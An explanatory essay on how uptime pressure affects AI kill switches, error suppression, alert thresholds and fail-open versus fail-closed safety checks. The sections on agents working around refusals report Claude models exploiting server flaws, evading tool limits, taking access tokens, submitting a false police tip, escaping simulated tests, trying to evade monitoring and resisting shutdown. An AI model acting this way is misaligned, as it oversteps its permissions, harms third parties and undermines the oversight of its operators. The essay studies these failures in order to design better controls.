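The time to stop runs from the decision to stop a system until its last action ends. It matters because agents act quickly. If a service performs 50 actions a second and needs three minutes to stop, it performs 50 × 180 = 9,000 actions after the decision. If each action is a $40 refund, the total cost is $360,000.

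Several delays make up the total:

- *Detection* comes before the decision, so it isn't part of the time to stop, but actions during it do the same harm. If an alert goes out at once and the engineer takes five minutes to reach a keyboard, the service takes 15,000 actions in the meantime.
- *Authority* is the wait for someone who may use the control. If the engineer has to wake a manager and that takes one minute, it allows 3,000 actions.
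- *Propagation* is the time the command needs to reach every copy of the program. At 90 seconds, it allows 4,500.
- *Work in progress* is what each copy finishes after the command arrives. If every copy uses the whole of Kubernetes' 30-second allowance at full speed, it allows 1,500.

The last three add up to the three minutes. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a tianpan.co blog post about AI agents, explains how ordinary settings can delay an electronic command by ninety seconds. After the engineer changes a setting in a central system, the system takes one to three seconds to copy it to other regions. A cache may keep supplying the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds, and each server may check for a new value only once a minute. In the worst case these delays add up to about a minute and a half to two minutes, a total nobody chose. The post's opening story,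 in which a kill switch takes 43 minutes, names no company and is best read as an illustration.

The figure of 9,000 is based on the service running at full speed until the end. Servers that check once a minute usually check at different times, so on average half are still running during that minute, and together they take about 1,500 actions instead of 3,000.

Only part of the delay protects uptime. Waiting for a manager does not, but Kubernetes' 30-second grace period lets a program finish its requests without returning errors to users. Caches reduce the load on the central system and can also keep a service working if that system fails.

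A slow stop is also harder to justify. In the earlier example, a stop cost $200,000 and avoided $10 million of harm if the alarm was real, so it was worthwhile when the chance of a real alarm was at least 2%. If the $10 million of harm builds up evenly over ten minutes, a stop that takes three minutes avoids only $7 million, and the threshold rises to 2.9%. A stop that takes nine minutes avoids only $1 million, and the threshold rises to 20%. An operator with slow controls can therefore have good reason to ignore alarms that would justify a stop if the controls were faster.

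### Recovery that respects a stop

Three designs let software recover from crashes without undoing a stop, and all of them adapt techniques that reliability engineers already use.

The simplest fix is to record "off" as the desired state. When the desired number of copies is zero, the same Kubernetes loop that would have restarted the agent removes any running copy, so the automation enforces the stop. The agent can also check the record before each action, so that it does nothing if something else starts it, such as an old job or a forgotten schedule. The record has to be stored somewhere the agent can't edit.

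A second design uses a *lease*, a permission that expires unless something renews it. SQS uses leases for recovery. A worker's claim on a job lapses after 30 seconds unless the worker extends it, and after 12 hours regardless of extensions. The retailer could put a similar lease on each agent's permission to issue refunds. A separate service would renew it every minute, after checking that nobody had ordered a stop. To stop the agents, the engineer would tell that service to stop renewing. Even agents that the engineer can't reach or doesn't know about would lose their permission within a minute. At 50 actions a second, that would allow at most 3,000 more actions, or 250 with five-second leases.

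Short leases reduce uptime when the renewal service fails. If it fails for two minutes, agents with five-second leases lose nearly all of that time. With ten-minute leases, most agents would work through the failure, but a stop could take ten minutes and allow 30,000 actions. A company that is paid for uptime therefore has a reason to choose long leases. Comparing the leases that companies choose for agents doing similar work would test fairly directly whether uptime pressure slows stops.

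A lease can still fail if an agent checks its permission, stalls for a minute and then sends the payment. The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number attached to each permission that increases with each new one. Suppose the agents hold number 41. To stop them, the engineer sets the payment system to accept nothing below 42. The system then rejects a late refund carrying 41, even if the agent that sent it never received the stop order. This works only if the system that makes the payment checks the number. If an outside payment company doesn't, the retailer has to route every refund through its own system that does.

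## Error suppression in code and in AI agents

The retailer's engineer could decide to stop the refunds only because somebody in the finance department had noticed them. *Error suppression* means handling a failure so that the program keeps running, and people may not see the failure. They then learn later that they have a decision to make, which can do more harm than a slow stop.

Programmers suppress errors for ordinary reasons. A shop's website shouldn't go blank because one photograph failed to load, and an engineer who gets messages about every dropped connection will soon stop reading them.

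### How a program hides a failure

Suppose the assistant refunds a late order if the courier's system has no record of delivering it. When that system is down, the lookup raises an *exception*, a signal that ends the request unless some code catches it. A developer could write the lookup in either of these ways:

```python
# Version A: a failed lookup ends the request
delivered = courier.was_delivered(order_id)
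if not delivered:
    refund(order_id)
```

```python
# Version B: a failed lookup counts as "not delivered"
try:
    delivered = courier.was_delivered(order_id)
except Exception:
    delivered = False
if not delivered:
    refund(order_id)
```

With version A, a courier outage causes server errors. Customers get an apology instead of a refund, the engineer sees the error rate climb, and the failed requests use up the error budget. Version B catches the exception and substitutes a default value, so it refunds every order it looks up during the outage. The engineer's screens show nothing wrong, just as on the night the finance department called.

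A more careful developer would catch only the exception that means "courier unavailable", add one to a count that engineers monitor, and pass the order to staff. The customer still gets an answer, and engineers can see that lookups are failing. This code degrades gracefully without suppressing the error, but it takes more work to write.

If managers judge a team by its share of successful requests, version B makes the team look better than version A does. An uptime target can therefore reward error suppression, even if nobody intends it to.

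Retries can hide a failure too. If 10% of lookups fail at random and the program tries each one up to three times, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% fail all three times, and the service still appears to meet a 99.9% target. If half the lookups fail, 12.5% of requests fail all three tries. An engineer who monitors only the final result sees almost nothing wrong until the courier's system is failing badly. Counting the retries would give an earlier warning with little extra work.

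### Ignored errors behind large outages

Suppression can also damage uptime. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five widely used programs that store or process data across many servers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew the failures at random from serious user reports dated 2010 or later, read the logs and code for each, and reproduced 73 of them. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

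Of those 48 failures, 44 (92%) happened because the software incorrectly handled a non-fatal error it had detected. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

In 12 of the catastrophic cases, the code ignored the error or only logged it. HBase, for example, splits a table when it grows too large. In one case, the split failed after HBase had removed its record of the old section but before it had created the new ones. The error handler logged the error and carried on, and users lost data. The developers fixed the bug by making the program retry the split.

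A MapReduce case comes closer to the problem of stopping an agent. After a rare restart of the system's central manager, the programs managing individual jobs were supposed to shut down. The code wrote "shutting down" in the log and did nothing else, because a developer had left a "TODO" note where the cleanup belonged. One user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 servers to try to kill the programs by hand. An engineer relying on the log would have thought the programs had shut down.

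The programs had logged all but one of the ignored errors. But when Yuan and colleagues reproduced failures on small test systems, a typical failure produced 824 log messages, so someone with no reason to look for the error would probably miss it.

Making programs halt at every error would be a poor remedy. In four of the catastrophic failures, the code shut down the whole system over a minor problem. HDFS's storage servers were meant to exit if their software version was incompatible, but a developer wrote the rule so broadly that a brief glitch on the central server made them all exit.

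These shares are rough. If the 48 catastrophic failures are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on the 25% share is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The study also covers only failures that users reported, so it leaves out errors that programs handled well and errors that nobody noticed. Its definition of "catastrophic" depends on lost access or lost data, so a service that refunded the wrong orders all night would probably not have qualified. Only one of the failures in which the system gave an incorrect result counted as catastrophic.

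For outages, the findings support the rival claim that good reliability engineering makes systems easier to control. Ignored errors took services down, so a company that wants uptime has a reason to find them. Finding them also takes little work. Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple tool that searches code for careless error handlers, and developers of nine systems fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found. The researchers attribute many of the mistakes to sloppiness, and they don't report that developers made them to protect an uptime target. But a company has much less incentive to remove error suppression when it leads to a wrong answer that counts as a success.

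### Bad answers that count as successes

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

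Willison (2025) quotes the dates of the faults from Anthropic's status page. One fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and got worse on August 29. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. By contrast, when Claude returned errors in August 2026, Anthropic posted updates the same night.

The faults were hard to see because they initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A language model's answers vary in quality, so a small decline is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor and a fault raises the share to 6%. In a sample of 200 graded answers, chance typically moves the result by about 1.5 points, more than the 1-point rise caused by the fault. The company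 would have to grade about 1,900 answers for the rise to be twice the typical chance variation.

An ordinary uptime monitor would not have helped much either, because it would record a fluent but poor answer as a successful request. Unlike in version B of the refund code, no developer had to catch an exception to hide the problem, and the servers may never have raised one.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power at their expense, which would have meant sacrificing correctness to keep the service running. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and attributes the complaints entirely to bugs. The case is therefore better evidence that uptime measures miss some faults than that pressure for uptime causes them. Users can't easily check such a denial from the answers alone, and they may not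 notice deliberate changes either. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced safeguards for Claude Fable 5, hidden from the user, that make some answers less effective.

### Alerts and the people who read them

A company can also suppress an error after the software has detected it, by setting the alert threshold so high that nobody hears about it. Suppose the retailer normally issues about 100 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault adds 25 wrong refunds an hour at $40 each. If the hourly totals follow a bell curve, the choice of threshold has these effects:

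| Alert when hourly refunds exceed | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16 a month | 1.4 hours | $1,400 |
| 130 | 1 a month | 3.2 hours | $3,200 |
| 140 | 1 every 3.6 years | 15 hours | $15,000 |

The lowest threshold finds the fault fastest, but it could wake an engineer every other night. People who get many false alarms start to dismiss real ones, which is known as *alert fatigue*. If the retailer has one real fault a year, about one alert in 200 at the lowest threshold will be real, so an engineer who ignores an alert will nearly always be right.

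Raising the threshold to 130 delays detection by nearly two hours, but about one alert in 13 is then real, which may make a stop more likely. If a stop requires at least a 2% chance that the alarm is real, as in the earlier example, an alert at the middle threshold would justify stopping, but an alert at the lowest would need further evidence. The threshold of 140 is hard to defend because it avoids one false alarm a month but lets a real fault run for most of a day. Designers of automated vehicles face a similar trade-off over unnecessary braking.

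AI companies have this problem in their own safety work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag flawed training tasks, such as those that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and a person then had to judge each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training too long. Alert fatigue, haste and honest disagreement are all plausible explanations. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate.

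The pressure in this case came from the pace of development, and no customer's uptime depended on the reviewers' decisions. A company can therefore miss warnings for commercial reasons unrelated to uptime.

### When an agent works around a refusal

In an ordinary program, a developer decides in advance what happens when a step fails. An agent's program usually sends the error message back to the model, which chooses what to do next. If the payment system rejects a refund, the model might tell the customer, try again, look for another account with permission, or issue store credit instead. If one of these routes works, the operator may see only a finished task. The rejection is in the agent's log, but nothing has alerted anyone to it.

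Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes this behavior on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

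Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

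Nobody had ordered Claude to stop in these cases, so they don't show that it would disobey such an order. But they are relevant to the stop that the retailer's engineer is likely to use, which is revoking the refund permission. The agent encounters this as a failed step, much like a closed website or a missing token. The stop works if the payment system enforces it and the agent has no other way to pay. It is less secure if the engineer relies on the model to accept the refusal.

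This behavior seems to be rare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found through monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But at a rate just below that limit, a company whose agents produce ten million responses a day would have nearly 1,000 circumventions a day.

### Two months to find a false tip

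The best-known case in the October report is a poor example of persistence. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

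Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. By most accounts, the company told the police nine days later, on October 7.

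The company missed a more serious incident for longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's system during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three other incidents but left out the set of transcripts containing this one. Staff discovered the omission in August. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incidents as serious as those four.

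Records existed in both cases, as they did for the ignored errors in the logs that Yuan and colleagues studied. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a test after it ends can improve later tests but is too late to stop that one.

When Anthropic disclosed the October cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This feature-level stop shows that the company will give up some capability as a precaution. But it is a weak test of uptime pressure because it did not affect paying customers.

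### Whether rewards for finishing make agents carry on

Developers sell agents as a way to get tasks finished, and they train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. These rewards might discourage a model from stopping when it meets an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle blocks 10% of tasks, and a workaround succeeds half the time. If a finished task earns 1 point and an unfinished one earns nothing, a model that stops at every obstacle averages 0.90 points, and a model that tries the workaround averages 0.95. Training will favor the workaround unless the grader detects and penalizes it.

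The developer could give 0.6 points for stopping at an obstacle, which would raise the cautious model's average to 0.96. But if the grader can't tell a real obstacle from a difficult task, the model would score higher by giving up on any task it had less than a 60% chance of finishing, and customers would not pay much for an agent that did that.

Anthropic has tested part of this mechanism. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model in simulated situations, with another AI model imitating the responses of outside systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated infrastructure and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

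The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes this fairly strong evidence that training can produce the behavior. But Anthropic chose tasks that rewarded cheating, and a reward for honestly finishing a task may not have the same effect. The company says tasks that are impossible without cheating also contribute disproportionately to bad behavior. Those tasks are closer to the retailer's situation, because the only way to earn the reward is to get around the obstacle.

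Evidence about the real incidents is less direct. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training contributed to them but says cheating in training was not the only cause. Test design may also contribute. Security tests favor persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and agents often look for another route when a target is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

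In other security tests, testers had told models that their environment was a simulation. Anthropic thinks that when the models found evidence of the real internet, they may have explained it away and kept believing they were in a simulation. The effect would be similar to version B of the refund code, where a convenient assumption replaces the warning and the work continues.

The experiment didn't vary commercial pressure, so the commercial part of the argument is only an inference. Plausibly, customers' demand for finished tasks leads developers to reward persistence, and this carries over to agents in ordinary use. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to discourage reckless persistence, since an agent that damages a customer's systems is hard to sell.

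Anthropic also made some decisions that slowed its work. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. Those tests supplied the start of the model's work, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they suggest that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more reckless.

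Some models have also resisted shutdown in artificial experiments, although Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

In Anthropic's internal security tests, when a monitor detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it now blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an error message alone would give the model another chance to find a way around the block. Anthropic also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools will catch new workarounds.

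## What happens to requests when the safety check is down

A monitor can block an agent's action only while the monitor is working. Suppose the retailer adds a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI model that reads each message and each proposed refund and blocks the ones that look wrong. The classifier will sometimes crash, lose its connection or take too long, so someone has to decide in advance what the assistant does when that happens. An assistant that *fails open* lets requests through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* refuses them until the classifier works again.

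### What a check costs in uptime

A fail-closed service works only when both the model and the check work. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. Monthly downtime doubles from about 43 minutes to 86. A provider that promised 99.9% availability would miss its target even though each part met it, and under AWS's or Microsoft's terms it could owe customers a 10% credit.

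More checks mean more downtime. Microsoft lets customers place checks at four points in an agent's work: the user's input, the agent's calls to tools, the tools' responses and the final output. If a model and four separate checks were each available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all five would be available at once only 99.5% of the time, leaving 3.6 hours of downtime a month. Actual downtime is probably lower, because checks that share servers tend to fail at the same time. A check that fails only when the model is also down adds no downtime.

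A fail-open service keeps its 99.9% uptime when the safety check is down because it continues to answer requests without checking them. If it handles 10 million requests a day and the check is down 0.1% of the time, it lets through an average of 10,000 unchecked requests a day. These probably won't be spread evenly. If the check fails once a month for 43 minutes, about 300,000 unchecked requests go through in that time and none during the rest of the month.

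Requests can also go unchecked when the safety check is running normally, because software usually waits only a few seconds for a result. Suppose one check in 200 takes more than two seconds and one in 2,000 takes more than five. At 10 million requests a day, a fail-open service that waits two seconds lets through 50,000 unchecked requests daily. One that waits five seconds lets through 5,000, but some of its answers are slower.

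A spare copy of the check removes most of the conflict. If two copies fail independently and either can run the check alone, failing closed adds less than three seconds of downtime a month. But copies don't fail independently when the same faulty update reaches all of them, which is how large outages at Google and Cloudflare began.

### What filters do by default

Microsoft's filter for AI models on Azure fails open. It screens prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the usual success code, 200, and contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An older version of the page, *Content filtering*, describes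 the same behavior.

Azure returns a 400 error when its filter blocks a prompt, but it can return a 200 for the same prompt when the filter is down. A developer who monitors only error codes could therefore see fewer errors during a filter outage than on a normal day. Developers who know about the error object can make their applications fail closed by discarding any answer that contains it.

Google's Model Armor also fails open when a customer connects it to Gemini through Google's own platform. Model Armor screens for risks such as sensitive data and attempts to manipulate the model. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips this screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. Promptfoo's *Testing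 Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that a normal answer therefore doesn't prove the screening ran, so customers need to track skipped checks in their logs.

OpenAI offers developers a library of checks called Guardrails. Its default setting is called "Fail-Safe" in the *Quickstart*, but it fails open. If a check can't run, the library returns the same result as if the check had found no violation, much like version B of the refund code. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike an outage, which eventually ends, a misspelled model name would leave the check off until somebody noticed. Google's integration handles this better because it still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions. Developers can switch OpenAI's library to a "Fail-Secure" mode, which raises an error when a check can't run.

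Several products that connect applications to other companies' safety checks block requests by default when the check is down. MuleSoft, whose gateway can send prompts to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, rejects a request with a 503 error if the check fails or takes more than five seconds. LiteLLM also blocks requests when the check described in its *Vigil Guard* is unreachable. Acteon, a small software project, explains this choice by saying that people who turn on a safety check expect the software to block anything the check hasn't seen. With Fiddler's check, LiteLLM by default blocks the request if the whole service is unreachable but lets it through if one of the service's detectors fails or times out.

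The closest comparison is between two integrations of the same product, Model Armor. On Google's platform, a Model Armor error lets the request continue. When Model Armor is used through the LiteLLM gateway, an error while scanning an attachment blocks the request by default. Google earns money when Gemini answers and can owe credits when it doesn't, so it has a reason to fail open that a maker of gateway software mostly lacks. Google also describes its integration as "built for high availability during connection failures", which is fairly direct evidence that concern for uptime shaped a safety control. But OpenAI's library also fails open, and no uptime promise seems to depend on it, so contracts can't be the whole explanation.

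Documented defaults cover only the failures that designers expected. A provider that prefers to fail open can still fail closed by accident, as happened when a faulty filter change caused the Gemini errors of February 2026.

### Google Cloud's red button

On June 12, 2025, a faulty usage check disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Requests to Google's APIs depend on Service Control, a system that confirms the customer has permission and hasn't exceeded its quota. On May 29, Google had added code for a new quota check. The code reached every region without trouble because no policy used it yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a new policy with blank fields entered the system and spread around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks,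 so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google's engineers had built a kill switch, which they called a "red button", for the new check. They began work on the incident within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The button was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and they finished rolling it out within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The incident lasted about five hours, and the affected products included Gmail, Google Docs and Google Meet (Google, 2025).

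Even with Google's long experience in reliability and a switch built for such stops, it needed up to half an hour to carry one out after finding the cause. Reluctance to lose uptime can't explain the delay, because this stop would restore service. A safety stop that relied on similar machinery might take as long, and an agent service running at 50 actions a second would perform 90,000 actions in that time.

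Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open" and can keep serving requests when a check stops working. This makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour usually does little damage. It would be dangerous for permissions, because strangers could reach customers' data. Google plans to separate Service Control's functions, which would let it treat quotas and permissions differently, but it did not specify which checks would fail open.

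### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the outage to a machine-learning model that scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. A database change added duplicate entries to the model's configuration file. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic crashed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the last services recovered after almost six.

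Cloudflare's products failed in different ways that day. Its newer routing software returned errors, so for many websites the bot check failed closed. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots turned away real visitors. Cloudflare's login service for companies' internal applications showed an error page to anyone it couldn't verify, as a login check should. Its email service kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

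Failing closed also made the repair harder. Cloudflare's login page checks whether customers are human, and that check was down, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that during both outages the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed. The retailer's engineer could have the same problem if the stop control is behind a login system that fails closed on the night of the wrong refunds. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees had practiced the emergency procedures.

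A kill switch triggered the second outage, on December 5. Cloudflare (2025) was rushing out protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch. The switch had worked several times before, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs other rules. It correctly skipped the rule, but the next piece of code failed when it tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist. That bug had been there for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. TechInformed reported that Claude.ai was among the services that went down.

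Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, describes urgent fixes like this one as a trade-off between security and reliability. The outage is also a good reason to test a kill switch on every kind of component it might have to stop, since its past success on other components proved little.

The two outages had opposite effects on Cloudflare's ability to stop things quickly. After the first, Prince promised more global kill switches. After the second, the company began releasing most configuration changes in stages, with automatic monitoring, and the new system can handle control flags like the one that failed in December. Staged releases protect uptime by limiting the damage from a faulty switch, but they can also slow a switch that works. If a stop took ten minutes to reach every server instead of ten seconds, a service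 performing 50 actions a second could perform 30,000 actions before stopping instead of 500. Cloudflare's policy applies only "in most cases", which leaves room for emergency exceptions, and a company running AI agents would need one.

Cloudflare also changed what happens when a configuration file is corrupt. In December it promised to use a version known to work or let traffic through without a score, and it expected to let customers of some services choose between failing open and failing closed. By the following spring it had decided that its systems would first try the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, they fail open or closed depending on the product, and the bot check fails open.

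Failing stale would also suit AI safety filters, because yesterday's filter is probably almost as good as today's and much better than none. However, it only helps when a bad update breaks the filter, not when the servers that run the filter are down.

### When to let requests through

API7, which makes a gateway for AI services, advises customers to fail closed when strict enforcement matters more than availability. An operator can decide whether it does by adapting the earlier rule for stops. *q* is now the share of requests that the check would rightly block, rather than the chance that an alarm is real. *H* is the average harm from each of those requests if it gets through, and *C* is the loss from refusing a harmless request. Failing closed is better when *q* × *H*, the average harm from an unchecked request, is larger than *C*. This assumes that *q* is small and ignores the harmless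 requests that a working check blocks by mistake.

Some invented figures show how much the answer can vary within one company:

| Request | Share the check would rightly block | Harm from each | Average harm if unchecked | Cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a delivery | 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $0.002 | $0.10 | Fail open |
| Refund of $40 | 1 in 50 | $40 | $0.80 | $0.50 | Fail closed |
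| Question to a model that could help cause a disaster | 1 in a billion | $1 billion | $1 | $0.10 | Fail closed |

The last row is the least certain. If only one request in 100 billion would lead to a disaster, the average harm falls to one cent and failing open looks better. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability, although the company knows its uptime to two decimal places. The company also bears most of the loss from a refusal and perhaps little of the harm from a disaster.

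Refusals can cause serious harm too. A parent whose child has swallowed cleaning fluid needs an answer immediately, and a generic apology could waste minutes. A fail-closed assistant should at least show emergency numbers without relying on the model.

Companies get much better feedback when a check wrongly fails closed than when it wrongly fails open. If it fails closed, error rates jump, customers complain and the company may publish a report on what went wrong, whereas if it fails open, the requests succeed and any harm may appear later or somewhere else. A company that learns mainly from outages will therefore tend to make more of its checks fail open, including some that shouldn't. Google and Cloudflare both moved toward failing open after their outages, which was probably right for quotas and bot scores but would be risky for a check on dangerous requests.

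A service has several options between letting every request through and refusing them all. It could fail open for the first minute, to cover brief glitches, and then fail closed. At 10 million requests a day, a 43-minute failure would then let through about 7,000 unchecked requests instead of 300,000. The retailer could also keep answering questions but hold refunds in a queue until the check is working again, so most customers would face only a delay.

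Another option is to ask a person. This option is becoming more relevant as automated checks replace human approval of agents' actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that an automated check would review actions by default in most Claude apps on several plans, instead of asking the user to approve each one. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If a check like this goes down, returning to user approval keeps some protection and lets the work continue.

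The choice between failing open and failing closed also applies to the kill switch. Suppose the refund agent checks for an "off" record before each payment. If it fails open when it can't reach that record, it keeps paying even if an engineer has switched it off. A lease fails closed, because an agent that can't renew its permission loses it. The retailer could let delivery questions fail open and still require a valid lease for every refund.

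## The cost of blocking harmless requests

A safety classifier that never goes down still causes problems for the retailer, because it blocks some harmless requests by mistake. A customer whose genuine complaint is refused may phone the call center or shop elsewhere. A large service may make thousands of these *false-positive blocks* a day, each a small unnecessary stop. A refusal usually counts as a success or as the customer's own error, so these blocks barely affect measured uptime, and the pressure to reduce them comes from users.

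### When to block one request

Suppose the classifier estimates the probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *c* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting the request through costs *p* × *L* on average. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

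*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a wrongly refused refund costs the retailer $0.50 and a wrongly paid one costs $40, the threshold is 0.50 / 40.50, or about 1.2%. If the harm is $1 million, the threshold falls to about one in two million. A classifier can't reliably estimate probabilities that small, so for the worst harms the operator has to set the threshold largely by judgment.

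The earlier rule for stopping a whole system was *p* > *C*/*H*, because the operator loses the service whether or not the alarm is real. The rule for blocking a single request differs because blocking a harmful request loses nothing of value. The two rules give almost the same answer when wrongly blocking a harmless request does much less damage than letting a harmful one through.

The harm from a wrong block depends on who is asking and why. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions from public health documents. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but Azure's filter rejected "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the model saw it, so the people who most needed a correction got an error. This is one customer's report on a support forum, though a Microsoft moderator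 agreed that the filter sometimes blocks safe requests. A volunteer suggested having the application reword such questions in neutral language before sending them. That would probably work, but legitimate customers would be learning to get around the filter.

### Why most blocks are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. Most of the blocks are wrong even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1.

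The ratio of 105 to 1 doesn't make the classifier a bad one. Compared with having no filter, it is worthwhile if a missed harm costs more than 105 wrong blocks. But the operator can also choose a looser cutoff, as in these invented figures for the same 10 million requests:

| Cutoff | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks per right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 950 | 99,990 | 105 |
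| Medium | 900 | 19,998 | 22 |
| Loose | 800 | 5,000 | 6 |

Moving from the medium to the strict cutoff stops 50 more harmful requests and blocks 79,992 more harmless ones, or about 1,600 for each extra harmful request stopped. Moving from the loose to the medium cutoff blocks about 150. The medium cutoff is best if letting one harmful request through is as bad as blocking 500 harmless ones, and the strict cutoff is best if it is as bad as blocking 10,000.

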